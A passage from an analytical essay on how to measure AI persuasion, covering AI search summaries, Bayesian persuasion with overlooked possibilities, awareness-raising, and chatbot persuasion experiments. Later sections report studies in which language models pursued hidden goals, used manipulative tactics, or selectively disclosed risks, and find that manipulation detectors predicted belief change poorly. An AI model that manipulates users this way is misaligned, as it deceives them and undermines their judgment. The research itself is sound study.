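An earlier study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, supports the same conclusion. They recorded 68,879 distinct searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of those without.

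These data are observational, and questions that trigger an overview may need fewer clicks anyway, but the differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the query. They collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The randomized experiment is less open to these objections. Chapekis and colleagues didn't measure beliefs either.

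*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) did measure what people concluded. Participants answered questions about melatonin, antioxidants and traction using different search interfaces. Those who saw an AI overview had significantly lower odds of a correct answer than those who saw ten ordinary links, but were about equally confident, which resembles the judge's situation. A conversational assistant made no significant difference to accuracy or confidence. Three questions are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, though, and the share of correct answers ranged from 33% for traction to 89% for melatonin.

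### What people do with the time they save

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that reading takes time and attention that people may have better uses for. Suppose the judge has two cases but time to read only one report. Without an assistant, she is right 100% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. With an assistant's summaries, she is right 95% of the time in both, so her average rises from 85% to 95%. A researcher who studied only the first case would report a loss of five percentage points.

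Some evidence supports the first step of this argument, that summaries save time. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two randomized experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people spent on a task. Accuracy was similar to that of traditional search when the model was correct. This condition matters because a person who skips the other sources is less likely to notice when the model is wrong. Aral and colleagues also found that AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search and cited more low-credibility sources.

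People then use the attention they save to learn about something else. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. All of them searched the same archive, but a randomly chosen group also saw AI answers with links to articles above the usual results. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. They also consumed information on a wider range of topics.

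Lee and colleagues count an AI answer as consumed if it appeared on the page, and they infer its topics from the articles it cites. They didn't test whether readers understood or remembered the answers. The 6% rise in articles opened doesn't depend on assuming that readers consumed the answers, and is better evidence that summaries don't necessarily replace reading.

On Google, by contrast, Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches between people with and without overviews, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits to outside sites in total. Newspaper readers may search out of general interest, and each answer may suggest another question, whereas many people use Google to settle one question and then stop. Some Google users may spend the saved time learning elsewhere, but neither experiment tracked what people knew by the end of the day.

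## Possibilities and questions that the prior leaves out

The judge in the criminal trial considers two possibilities, that the defendant is guilty and that the defendant is innocent. Suppose an AI assistant asks her whether there was a crime at all, which she had not considered. The question contains no evidence, but it could change her verdict. Her prior can't serve as a baseline for measuring this change, because it doesn't include the possibility that there was no crime.

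### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a possibility

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a judge who is certain that there was a crime will keep the probability of "no crime" at zero after any message that could arise when there was a crime. If a message could arise only when there was no crime, the rule is undefined because it would divide zero by zero.

Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy) also fails when the prior is zero, because it contains the ratio of posterior to prior. Suppose the judge ends up with a probability of 0.2 for "no crime", and innocence and guilt keep their old ratio of 7 to 3. The divergence is 0.6 bits if "no crime" started at 1%, 1.9 bits if it started at one in 10,000, and 3.3 bits if it started at one in a million. It is infinite for any possibility that rises from zero, whether or not that possibility matters.

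Squared distance stays finite but measures the new possibility as if it were an ordinary update. The squared changes in the three probabilities add up to about 0.06. The prosecutor's best investigation scores 0.12 on the same measure, summed over all states.

### Hiding possibilities and surprising the judge

A sender who knows that the receiver has left out some possibilities can exploit the omission. *Hide or Surprise* (Galperti, 2015) gives the example of a lawyer who wants a judge to order a refund for a client. The lawyer knows that the damage to the client is 0, 1, 2 or 3 thousand dollars, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge has ruled out 1 and 3, and thinks that the damage is 0 with probability 0.7 or 2 with probability 0.3. The judge wants the refund to match the damage, while the lawyer wants it to be as large as possible. As in the criminal trial, the lawyer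 designs an investigation and has to report its result truthfully.

Without an investigation, the judge orders no refund. In the half of cases where the damage really is 0 or 2, the lawyer faces the same problem as the prosecutor and can get a refund of 2 in 60% of them, for an average of 1.2 across those cases.

In the other half, the damage is 1 or 3, and the lawyer can hide this or reveal it.

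- To hide a damage of 1, the lawyer uses a test result that almost always comes from a damage of 1 but very occasionally comes from a damage of 2. The judge has ruled out 1, so she concludes that the damage is 2. The same trick works for 3. If the lawyer always hides both amounts, the refund in these cases is 2, and the overall average is at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6.
- To reveal them, the lawyer produces evidence that rules out both 0 and 2. The judge then has to give up her prior, and Galperti assumes that she adopts the lawyer's. The lawyer can combine all the cases of 3 with an equal number of cases of 1, which leaves the judge undecided and willing to order 3. In the remaining cases she learns that the damage is 1. The overall average is at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.5.

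The best strategy mixes the two, as the table shows for 100 cases.

| Result of the investigation | Cases | True damage | Judge's belief | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the defendant | 20 | 0 | Certainly 0 | 0 |
| Points to 0 or 2 | 30 | 0 in 15 cases, 2 in 15 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 2 |
| Hides a damage of 1 | 30 | 1, almost always | Certainly 2 | 2 |
| Surprises the judge | 20 | 1 in 10 cases, 3 in 10 | 1 or 3, equally likely | 3 |

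The average refund is about 1.8, although the average damage is only 1. The lawyer can get as close to 1.8 as she wants but can't reach it, because a damage of 2 must sometimes produce the same result that hides a damage of 1. Otherwise, that result would prove the judge's list wrong.

The judge orders the right refund in 45% of cases under this strategy. She would be right 75% of the time if the lawyer never hid anything, and 35% of the time if the lawyer always did, which is no better than with no investigation.

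The 30 hidden cases would look harmless to a researcher who used the judge's prior as the baseline. The judge's belief in a damage of 2 rises from 0.3 to 1 in these cases, which is the correct update given her list. The researcher would find the error only by comparing the judge's beliefs with the true frequencies. Across all 100 cases, the judge's average belief in a damage of 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.45, while the true share is 0.15. Full disclosure would have lowered her average belief to 0.15.

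A sender can have reason to hide possibilities even without hostile motives. Suppose an adviser wants a client to set aside exactly what a repair will cost, but the client always adds 1 to the expected cost to be safe. The client thinks the cost will be 4, 5 or 6. If the true cost is 7 and the adviser says so, the client sets aside 8. If the adviser lets the client believe it is 6, the client sets aside 7, which is what the adviser wants. The adviser would reveal a cost of 10, because the client would otherwise set aside far too little. The adviser would also reveal a cost of 3, because the client would otherwise set aside at least 5 instead of 4. Galperti proves that this pattern is general when the client's preferred action doesn't respond too strongly to the facts. The adviser reveals everything below the client's range and may hide what lies just above it.

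### How the judge finds a new prior

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the judge should believe after evidence that she thought impossible. Galperti fills the gap with a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which the judge has several candidate priors and gives each a weight. She normally uses the one with the most weight and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the evidence is impossible under that prior, she reconsiders all the candidates. Write $w(\rho)$ for the weight of candidate $\rho$. After message $m$, its new weight is

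$$w_m(\rho) \propto w(\rho) \sum_\omega \pi(m|\omega)\,\rho(\omega)$$

Candidates that made the evidence likely gain weight. The judge then adopts the candidate with the most weight and applies Bayes' rule to it.

In the lawyer's example, she has one backup prior, which is the same as the lawyer's. The surprising result always occurs when the damage is 3 and a quarter of the time when it is 1. Under the backup prior, the probability that the damage is 3 and the result occurs is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The probability that the damage is 1 and the result occurs is also 0.1 (0.4 × 0.25), so after seeing the result she considers the two damage levels equally likely.

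Asking the judge for her probabilities beforehand would not reveal the backup. A second judge could report the same prior, 0.7 and 0.3, but have a backup in which damages of 1 and 3 are equally common. The same surprising result would leave her 80% sure of a damage of 3. Two judges with the same prior, evidence and procedure can therefore reach different beliefs. When a receiver has several backups, a slight change in the evidence can also make her switch between them and sharply change her beliefs. In one of Galperti's examples, such a switch lowers her belief in one state from 2/3 to 1/3.

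The judge in this model never considers the old and new possibilities together. She thinks the damage is 0 or 2 until the evidence excludes both, and then she thinks it is 1 or 3. This also limits the lawyer. If she had started from the lawyer's prior, she would order a refund of 1 with no evidence, and the best investigation would get an average of 2.05 instead of 1.8. But no test result can bring her to that prior, because every result either fits the possibilities she already considers or rules them all out. Galperti makes the same point with another example, and suggests that arguments about whether a theory is internally consistent might succeed where evidence can't. The standard model of persuasion leaves out such arguments, although a chatbot can easily make them.

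Galperti's *Persuasion* (2019), the final version of the theory, presents the problem as one of changing a listener's worldview. It gives the exact conditions under which changing the worldview is the persuader's best option, and shows when and how persuaders conceal evidence against it.

### Ruling something out and never having thought of it

The judge in the lawyer's example understands what a damage of 1 would mean and rejects it. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't have it in mind at all. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, explains the difference with bets. A person who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet everything she owns against it. If she is unaware of the event, she is also unaware of its opposite, and she behaves as if neither had any chance of happening.

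This test is hard to use on a particular person, because describing the bet makes her aware of the event. Surveys have the same problem. A researcher who asks the judge how likely it is that there was no crime puts the possibility in her mind, so the number she gives is not the belief she had before the question.

In *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, Li and Schipper (2024) distinguish raising awareness from giving information. Their example is the statement that a neighbor "may or may not have a prescriptive easement" on a property, meaning a right to use part of it, gained through long use. The statement is true whether or not the easement exists, so it would not change the beliefs of a Bayesian who already knew about such easements. But a buyer who had never thought about them now has a reason to hesitate. A chatbot's list of "things to consider" could influence people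 in the same way without making any factual claims.

Galperti's model can also describe an unaware judge, but only with an awkward assumption. The lawyer has to explain how the investigation works, including what it would find if the damage were 1. The judge therefore hears about this possibility, but the model requires her to disregard it until the evidence forces her to consider it. Galperti suggests she might suspect the lawyer of inventing it. If she took it seriously immediately, the case would be an ordinary persuasion problem with a longer list of states.

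### Making room for a new possibility

A less stubborn judge would add the new possibility to her list without giving up the old ones. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. When someone discovers a new possibility, she takes probability from all the old ones in proportion to what they had. If the new possibility gets probability $\delta$, each old state goes from $\mu_0(\omega)$ to

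$$(1-\delta)\,\mu_0(\omega)$$

Suppose the judge starts with probabilities of 0.7 for innocence and 0.3 for guilt, then realizes there may have been no crime and gives that possibility 0.2. Her probabilities become 0.56 for innocence, 0.24 for guilt and 0.20 for no crime, and innocence is still 7/3 times as likely as guilt. This is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs Bayes' rule backward. If she later learned that there was a crime, Bayes' rule would return her to 0.7 and 0.3.

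The rule doesn't determine $\delta$. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, quote Karni and Vierø's acknowledgment that the theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events. Suppose another judge puts guilt at 0.6 and convicts at 0.5 or more, and the defense raises the possibility that there was no crime. If she gives that possibility a probability of 0.1, her belief in guilt falls to 0.54 and she still convicts. If she gives it 0.2, her belief falls to 0.48 and she acquits. A researcher measuring the defense's influence can't predict from her original prior which will happen.

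Knowing $\delta$ may not settle every probability. Suppose a patient thinks that one drug never causes a rash and that another does so 30% of the time, and then learns that the first drug causes one 20% of the time. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probability of no rash from either drug is 0.56, and the probability of a rash from only the second is 0.24. The remaining 0.20 covers every case in which the first drug causes a rash, but reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide it. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the two effects are independent, which gives 0.14 for a rash from the first drug alone and 0.06 for a rash from both. They point out that independence fails when the risks have a common cause.

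Reverse Bayesianism offers a partial baseline, the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the first judge talks to an assistant and ends up with 0.40 for innocence, 0.40 for guilt and 0.20 for "no crime". If the assistant had only made her aware of the third possibility, she would still consider innocence 7/3 times as likely as guilt. But her probability of guilt, given that there was a crime, has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, so the assistant must have done more than mention a new possibility.

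That conclusion depends on whether the ratio should have stayed the same. Schipper doubts that people should keep their old ratios once they discover that their list of possibilities was incomplete, especially after an experience or idea that transforms their outlook. Philosophers disagree on this. Schipper also shows that a little self-doubt can be enough to change the ratio. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a prior that treats two states as equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes the first state twice as likely as the second. She uses whichever prior she is most confident in. She then becomes aware of something new, and sees ten ways to extend the first prior but only one way to extend the second. If she divides her 90% evenly, each extension of the first prior gets 9%, so she switches to the extension of the second, which has 10%. The ratio between the old states changes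 from 1 to 2, although she has seen no evidence about either of them.

Experiments give the rule some support. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found that people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, people eventually replaced their old model with a very different one. A researcher could therefore use the old ratios as a baseline when a conversation adds a little to someone's list of possibilities, but not when it changes how she sees the whole subject.

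People can also discover new links between things they already know. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about standing water and about yellow fever, but it had not occurred to them that standing water could contribute to the disease.

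Learning about a new action can change what people do without changing their beliefs about the facts. If an assistant tells the judge that she can adjourn the case and order another forensic test, she may do so while her belief in guilt stays at 0.3. A researcher who recorded only her beliefs would find no influence, and a record of only convictions and acquittals would have no category for an adjournment.

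### Who has a reason to mention it

If a receiver knows what information she hasn't been given, senders may find it hard to withhold it. Suppose a car's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the seller can prove which it is. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect 2, so a seller with a car of quality 3 would speak up. Buyers would then expect 1.5 from the silent sellers, so those with cars of quality 2 would speak up too. Buyers could then infer that any seller who stayed silent had a car of quality 1. Economists call this unraveling.

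*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that cautious, rational players reach this result if everyone is aware of everything, but may not if the receiver is unaware of something. A buyer who has never thought about flood damage doesn't notice that the seller didn't mention it, so she learns nothing from the silence. Her beliefs stay at her prior, and a measure based on that prior would put the seller's influence at zero.

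*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper 2025) reports an experiment in which people played a game of this kind. A seller could disclose verifiable information about two features of a good, and in one version the buyer was unaware of the second feature. The results matched the prediction that information would unravel only when buyers were aware of both features, but the cause was different from the one in the theory. Some sellers naively mentioned the second feature, which confused the buyers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sellers strategically exploit what buyers don't think of.

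Whether a sender wants to mention a possibility that the receiver has overlooked depends on how it makes the sender look. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a client who hires a contractor without knowing the contractor's costs or having thought of every level they could take. If she has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost contractor has a reason to mention them, because the contracts she would otherwise offer wouldn't be worth accepting. With three cost levels, the cheaper contractors also want her to know, since the existence of an expensive type makes them look better. With more levels, some of the cheaper contractors may not want her to know. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her, not even those with low costs, because they earn more while she is unaware that costs could be so low.

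Li and Schipper's auction model has a similar result. If a seller must tell either all bidders or none about a feature, and gives no further details, the seller mentions the feature exactly when its expected value to the bidders is positive. Winning bidders who don't know about the unmentioned features then pay more, on average, than they would if they knew about every feature.

Personalization can increase or reduce how much people are told. According to Li, Peitz and Zhao, in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects if more of its customers are unaware of them. But if the firm can target its messages precisely, it discloses more, because it can inform the customers who already suspect a problem without alerting the others. An AI system that answers each user separately has this ability almost by default, since it can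 describe side effects to users who ask about them and not mention them to anyone else.

Competition between senders may help. *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2012) models elections and finds that when candidates can target individual voters, the result is the same as if voters knew every issue and every candidate's position. This can fail if there is too little competition, if candidates can't target their messages, or if voters have a limited ability to reason about why a candidate raised an issue. When voters' reasoning is limited, negative campaigning can restore the result, because each candidate has a reason to bring up what a rival left out. Users who consult only one AI assistant don't benefit from this competition.

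### Choosing among familiar questions

A sender can also influence people who are aware of every possibility by changing which ones they think about. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that party A would handle the economy better and 80% sure that party B would handle immigration better. She votes for the party she expects to do better overall, giving the economy 60% of the weight and immigration 40%. Party A scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 and gets her vote. If a week of conversations about immigration reduces the economy's weight to 40% without changing her beliefs about the parties, party A scores 0.44 and loses her vote.

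Political scientists use the term "agenda setting" for influence over which issues people consider. The best evidence for it comes from the news media. In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small US news outlets, groups of which published articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the articles led to roughly 13,000 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume or 9% of a normal week's. Because the dates were random, it is clear that the articles caused the increase, but the experiment measured only what people said in public and may not reflect which issues they privately considered important.

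People usually choose the subject themselves when they use search engines and chatbots, and their priors affect the choice. In 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 studies of this "narrow search effect." People tended to pick search terms that reflected what they already believed, such as one about the risks of caffeine rather than its effects in general. The narrow results then limited how much their beliefs changed. This happened with both Google and ChatGPT. Prompting people to correct for the effect had limited success, but they changed their beliefs more when the researchers altered a search engine or chatbot to return broader results.

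In a search, the prior is therefore the belief that the evidence changes, and it also helps determine which evidence a person sees. Someone who searches for risks and finds them may barely change her mind, so a measure based on her prior would record little influence. The same search tool could have changed her mind considerably if it had interpreted her question more broadly. Broader results would also influence her, even if most people would welcome them, because the tool would have partly replaced her question with another.

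Evidence on whether AI suggestions change what people ask or write about is more limited. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks related to their own cultures, with or without AI autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', in content as well as style. This is good evidence that autocomplete can change what people write. But accepting a suggestion saves effort, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people thought about different things afterward.

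The *Washington Post* experiment comes closer to measuring AI's influence on the questions people ask, since readers who saw AI answers went on to search more often. There is especially little evidence about the follow-up questions that many chatbots suggest at the end of a reply. Counting how often users click on these suggestions would not be enough to measure their influence, because a user might have asked the same question anyway.

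### What people would have asked otherwise

To measure this kind of influence, researchers need a baseline made of questions instead of probabilities. One option is to ask people what they want to find out before they use the system, and to compare this with what they ask or consider important afterward. Another is to compare people who used the system with a randomly chosen group who used something else. Suppose researchers ask borrowers to list the questions they would want answered before taking out a loan, and get these invented results:

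| Question | Before | After using a chatbot | After using ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fee for early repayment? | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| Could another lender be cheaper? | 60% | 40% | 65% |

If we use the first lists as the baseline, the chatbot made 30% of borrowers think of the repayment fee. But most of them would have come across it through a search, so the chatbot itself added only 5 percentage points. The first lists understate the chatbot's effect on the question about other lenders. Its users list that question 20 points less often than they did before, and 25 points less often than people who searched.

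The comparison group is therefore a better baseline than the prior for a chatbot's effect, though the measured effect might be quite different if the group's members asked a friend or did nothing instead of searching.

The lists participants write beforehand are useful instead for seeing whether a particular person got what she came for. If she wanted to compare lenders and left without doing so, that is worth knowing even if a search engine would have distracted her just as much. But writing a list may make her stick to it, which would hide some of the chatbot's influence. Researchers could avoid this by asking only a random half for a list in advance.

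In either design, participants have to write the questions in their own words, because a checklist would make everyone aware of every item on it. Open answers are harder to score, since someone has to decide whether "Can I pay it off early?" and "Is there a fee for early repayment?" are the same question. They also miss possibilities that people considered briefly and dropped.

A third baseline is the list of questions that a well-informed, disinterested adviser would raise. It is the counterpart of the full-information baseline and, like it, makes nearly every source look deficient. Of the three, only this baseline can reveal a question missing from all the participants' lists, such as one about a side effect that no patient thought to ask about and no chatbot mentioned. But the adviser's list can be incomplete too, and no baseline will include a possibility that nobody has thought of.

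## The baselines used in experiments with AI systems and people

Experiments on AI persuasion compare what people think after talking to a chatbot with what they would have thought otherwise. Researchers have five main ways of estimating the latter, and only the first directly measures the prior used in Bayesian persuasion models.

| Baseline | What it estimates | Relation to the prior |
|---|---|---|
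| The person's own earlier rating | What she would say if only the conversation could change her answer | Her own report of the prior |
| A control group that nobody tries to persuade | What the treated group would have said, on average, without the persuasion | The group's average prior, plus any change from taking part in the study |
| A conversation on an unrelated topic | The same, after an equally long chat with an AI | The same, plus any effect of chatting itself |
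| A static text | What people would have said after reading about the subject instead | A posterior after a different message |
| A human persuader | What people would have said after talking to a person instead | A posterior after a different sender's message |

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these baselines to test whether AI can out-persuade skilled people with strong incentives to succeed. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how much each persuader changed agreement relative to the control group.

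| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's effect is about 13 points relative to an unrelated chat, but only 8 relative to laypeople. It beat the coached debaters in the same study by 4.1 points, but this lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths.

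All of these figures are correct, but which one to use depends on the question. A campaign that wants to replace its canvassers with AI needs the comparison with canvassers. Someone who wants to know how much AI adds to persuasion overall also needs to know whether it replaces canvassers or reaches people nobody would otherwise have contacted.

### The persuasion rate

A gain of nine points means something different when 40% of people already agree than when 90% do. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow adjust for this with the persuasion rate, the share of people a message won over among those who received it and would not otherwise have agreed:

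$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares who agree in the treated and control groups, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would agree if nobody received it. Suppose 49% of the treated group and 40% of the control group agree, everyone in the treated group received the message, and nobody in the control group did. Out of every 100 people, 60 would not agree without the message, and the message increased the number who agree by 9, so the rate is 9/60, or 15%. If only half the treated group had received it and the same shares agreed, the rate would be 30%.

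In the courtroom example, the judge convicts nobody by default, so the prosecutor's persuasion rate is the conviction rate, 60%. Under full disclosure, it would be 30%.

The formula assumes that the message drives nobody away. If it won over 15 people in every 100 and lost 6 who would have agreed without it, the net gain would still be 9 and the formula would still give a rate of 15%, although the message had persuaded 25% of those who would not otherwise have agreed.

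The persuasion rate also requires a yes-or-no outcome. An average rise of nine points on a 0–100 scale could mean that everyone moved nine points or that 9% of people moved from 0 to 100. Some trials report enough detail to calculate a rate anyway. In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. If none of them would have switched otherwise, the persuasion rate is 48%. Human persuaders converted 24–34%, depending on the group. With the best of these groups as the baseline, the AI's rate is (48 − 34)/66, or 21%.

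### The 2025 political trials

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between people whom a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

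Some participants read a static 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5. These differences imply that the message had about 70% of the conversation's effect. A researcher who used the message as the only baseline would report an effect of about 3 points instead of 10.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. For the elections, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates. In the US, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Donald Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition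 voters by about 10 points.

The choice of baseline again affects the result when an experiment compares two chatbots that argue for opposite sides. If one moves people an average of 4 points toward a candidate and the other moves them an average of 2 points away, the two groups end up 6 points apart. The gap measures how much the chatbot's side matters, but it is larger than the average shift either chatbot caused.

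Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. Real voters also have to choose to have the conversation. A typical conversation in the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

### How one-sided cards changed the result for health

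*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. The comparison group read flip cards, which also favored one option.

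The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint toward the promoted option. They counted it as "strengthened" if a person who was neutral or already leaned toward that option moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The table gives percentages calculated from their published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
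|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the odds of strengthening a belief were 3.5 times as high with the goal-only AI as with the cards, which were a few lines of text. In health, the odds were 0.73 times as high, so the AI appears to have done worse than the cards.

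Much of this contrast comes from the cards. With people's own earlier ratings as the baseline, the goal-only AI strengthened beliefs more often in health (50%) than in finance (42%), which reverses the ranking. If the health cards had been only as effective as the finance cards, the odds ratio for health would have been 4.9 instead of 0.73.

The researchers recognize this problem and suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. But the AI may also have been weaker in health, where participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it had only a goal, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. A group that saw no new information would have shown how many people changed their ratings anyway, and therefore how much the cards and the AI each contributed.

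The two outcome measures also ignore the size of a change. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip. A move from 98 to 99 counts as strengthening a belief, while a move from 60 to 79 does not.

The best baseline in this study for measuring the effect of manipulation itself is the AI that had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate. The instruction significantly increased belief change in three of the six rows of the table, one in finance and both in health. In policy, it raised the share of replies with manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not detectably change beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, but this could be because the model used them when someone was already resisting.

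### What can go wrong with a first rating

A person's own earlier rating is the closest match to the prior, but it can mislead in several ways, including through regression to the mean. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so the next rating tends to be less extreme even if nothing has happened. Suppose people's real confidence in a claim averages 65 with a standard deviation of 15, and each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. People who report 80 have an average real confidence of about 75. If a researcher selected them to talk to a chatbot that had no effect on their beliefs, their average rating would still fall by about 5 points.

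Regression to the mean is a concern for studies that recruit believers to change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and included only those who rated their belief at 50 or higher. In their second experiment, with 903 participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, but by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Regression to the mean can therefore explain little of the effect.

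The control group also makes it possible to calculate a persuasion rate. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the dialogue, compared with 1.5% in the control group. This gives a rate of 21.6/98.5, or 22%.

Asking people about a belief can also change it. They may stick to an answer they have already given, which would hide some of the influence, or start to doubt a belief once they have to explain it. Costello and colleagues tested part of this in their first experiment, with 1,290 participants. Participants normally explained their evidence before rating their belief, but one group rated it first. The table shows this test alongside several ablations, versions of the treatment that each remove or change one feature.

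| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Belief rated before explaining the evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement omits the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| People told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

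Only the last version differed clearly from the standard dialogue. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so timing or framing could still have smaller effects. It also doesn't show what happens if people give no first rating. Researchers could test that by asking only a random half of participants for a first rating. A control group alone wouldn't be enough, because giving a first rating might make people in the treated group resist persuasion without affecting the control group.

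De Clippel and Zhang use an empty message as a baseline. The version without facts is closer to that than an unrelated chat is, but it isn't empty, because the AI still said that the theory was false. The 3.8-point fall suggests that a fluent AI's disagreement has some effect, but that most of the change depends on evidence and argument.

In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect. This is close to the 70% implied by the 2025 political trial, even though one study concerned conspiracy theories and the other policies.

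### When manipulation detectors fail to predict belief change

Random changes in ratings are a bigger problem when researchers ignore the direction of change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one, or none. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation, such as one about the benefits of investing more money.

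The average absolute change from the first rating was 15.7 points, but the median change was near zero. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found an average absolute change of 15.8 points. These averages don't isolate the chatbots' influence, because random errors in the ratings also add to them. If each rating had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 14 points, the average absolute change would be about 15.7 points even if nobody's belief had changed. Errors that large may be unlikely, but smaller ones could still account for a substantial part of the average.

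Shen and colleagues then applied four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers conclude that recognizing manipulative language is a different task from predicting how much someone's belief will change.

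That conclusion is reasonable, but the baseline may make the detectors look worse than they are. The absolute change includes random error, changes that would have happened anyway and movement away from the chatbot's goal, none of which a manipulation detector should be able to predict. The direction of change does provide some information, since a harmful hidden goal doubled the odds that people would move toward the harmful belief.

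Language models that read the conversations did better at predicting changes, including their direction, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But they also saw each person's first rating, so they could have achieved some correlation by guessing that extreme ratings would move toward the middle.

### Why agreement is not a probability

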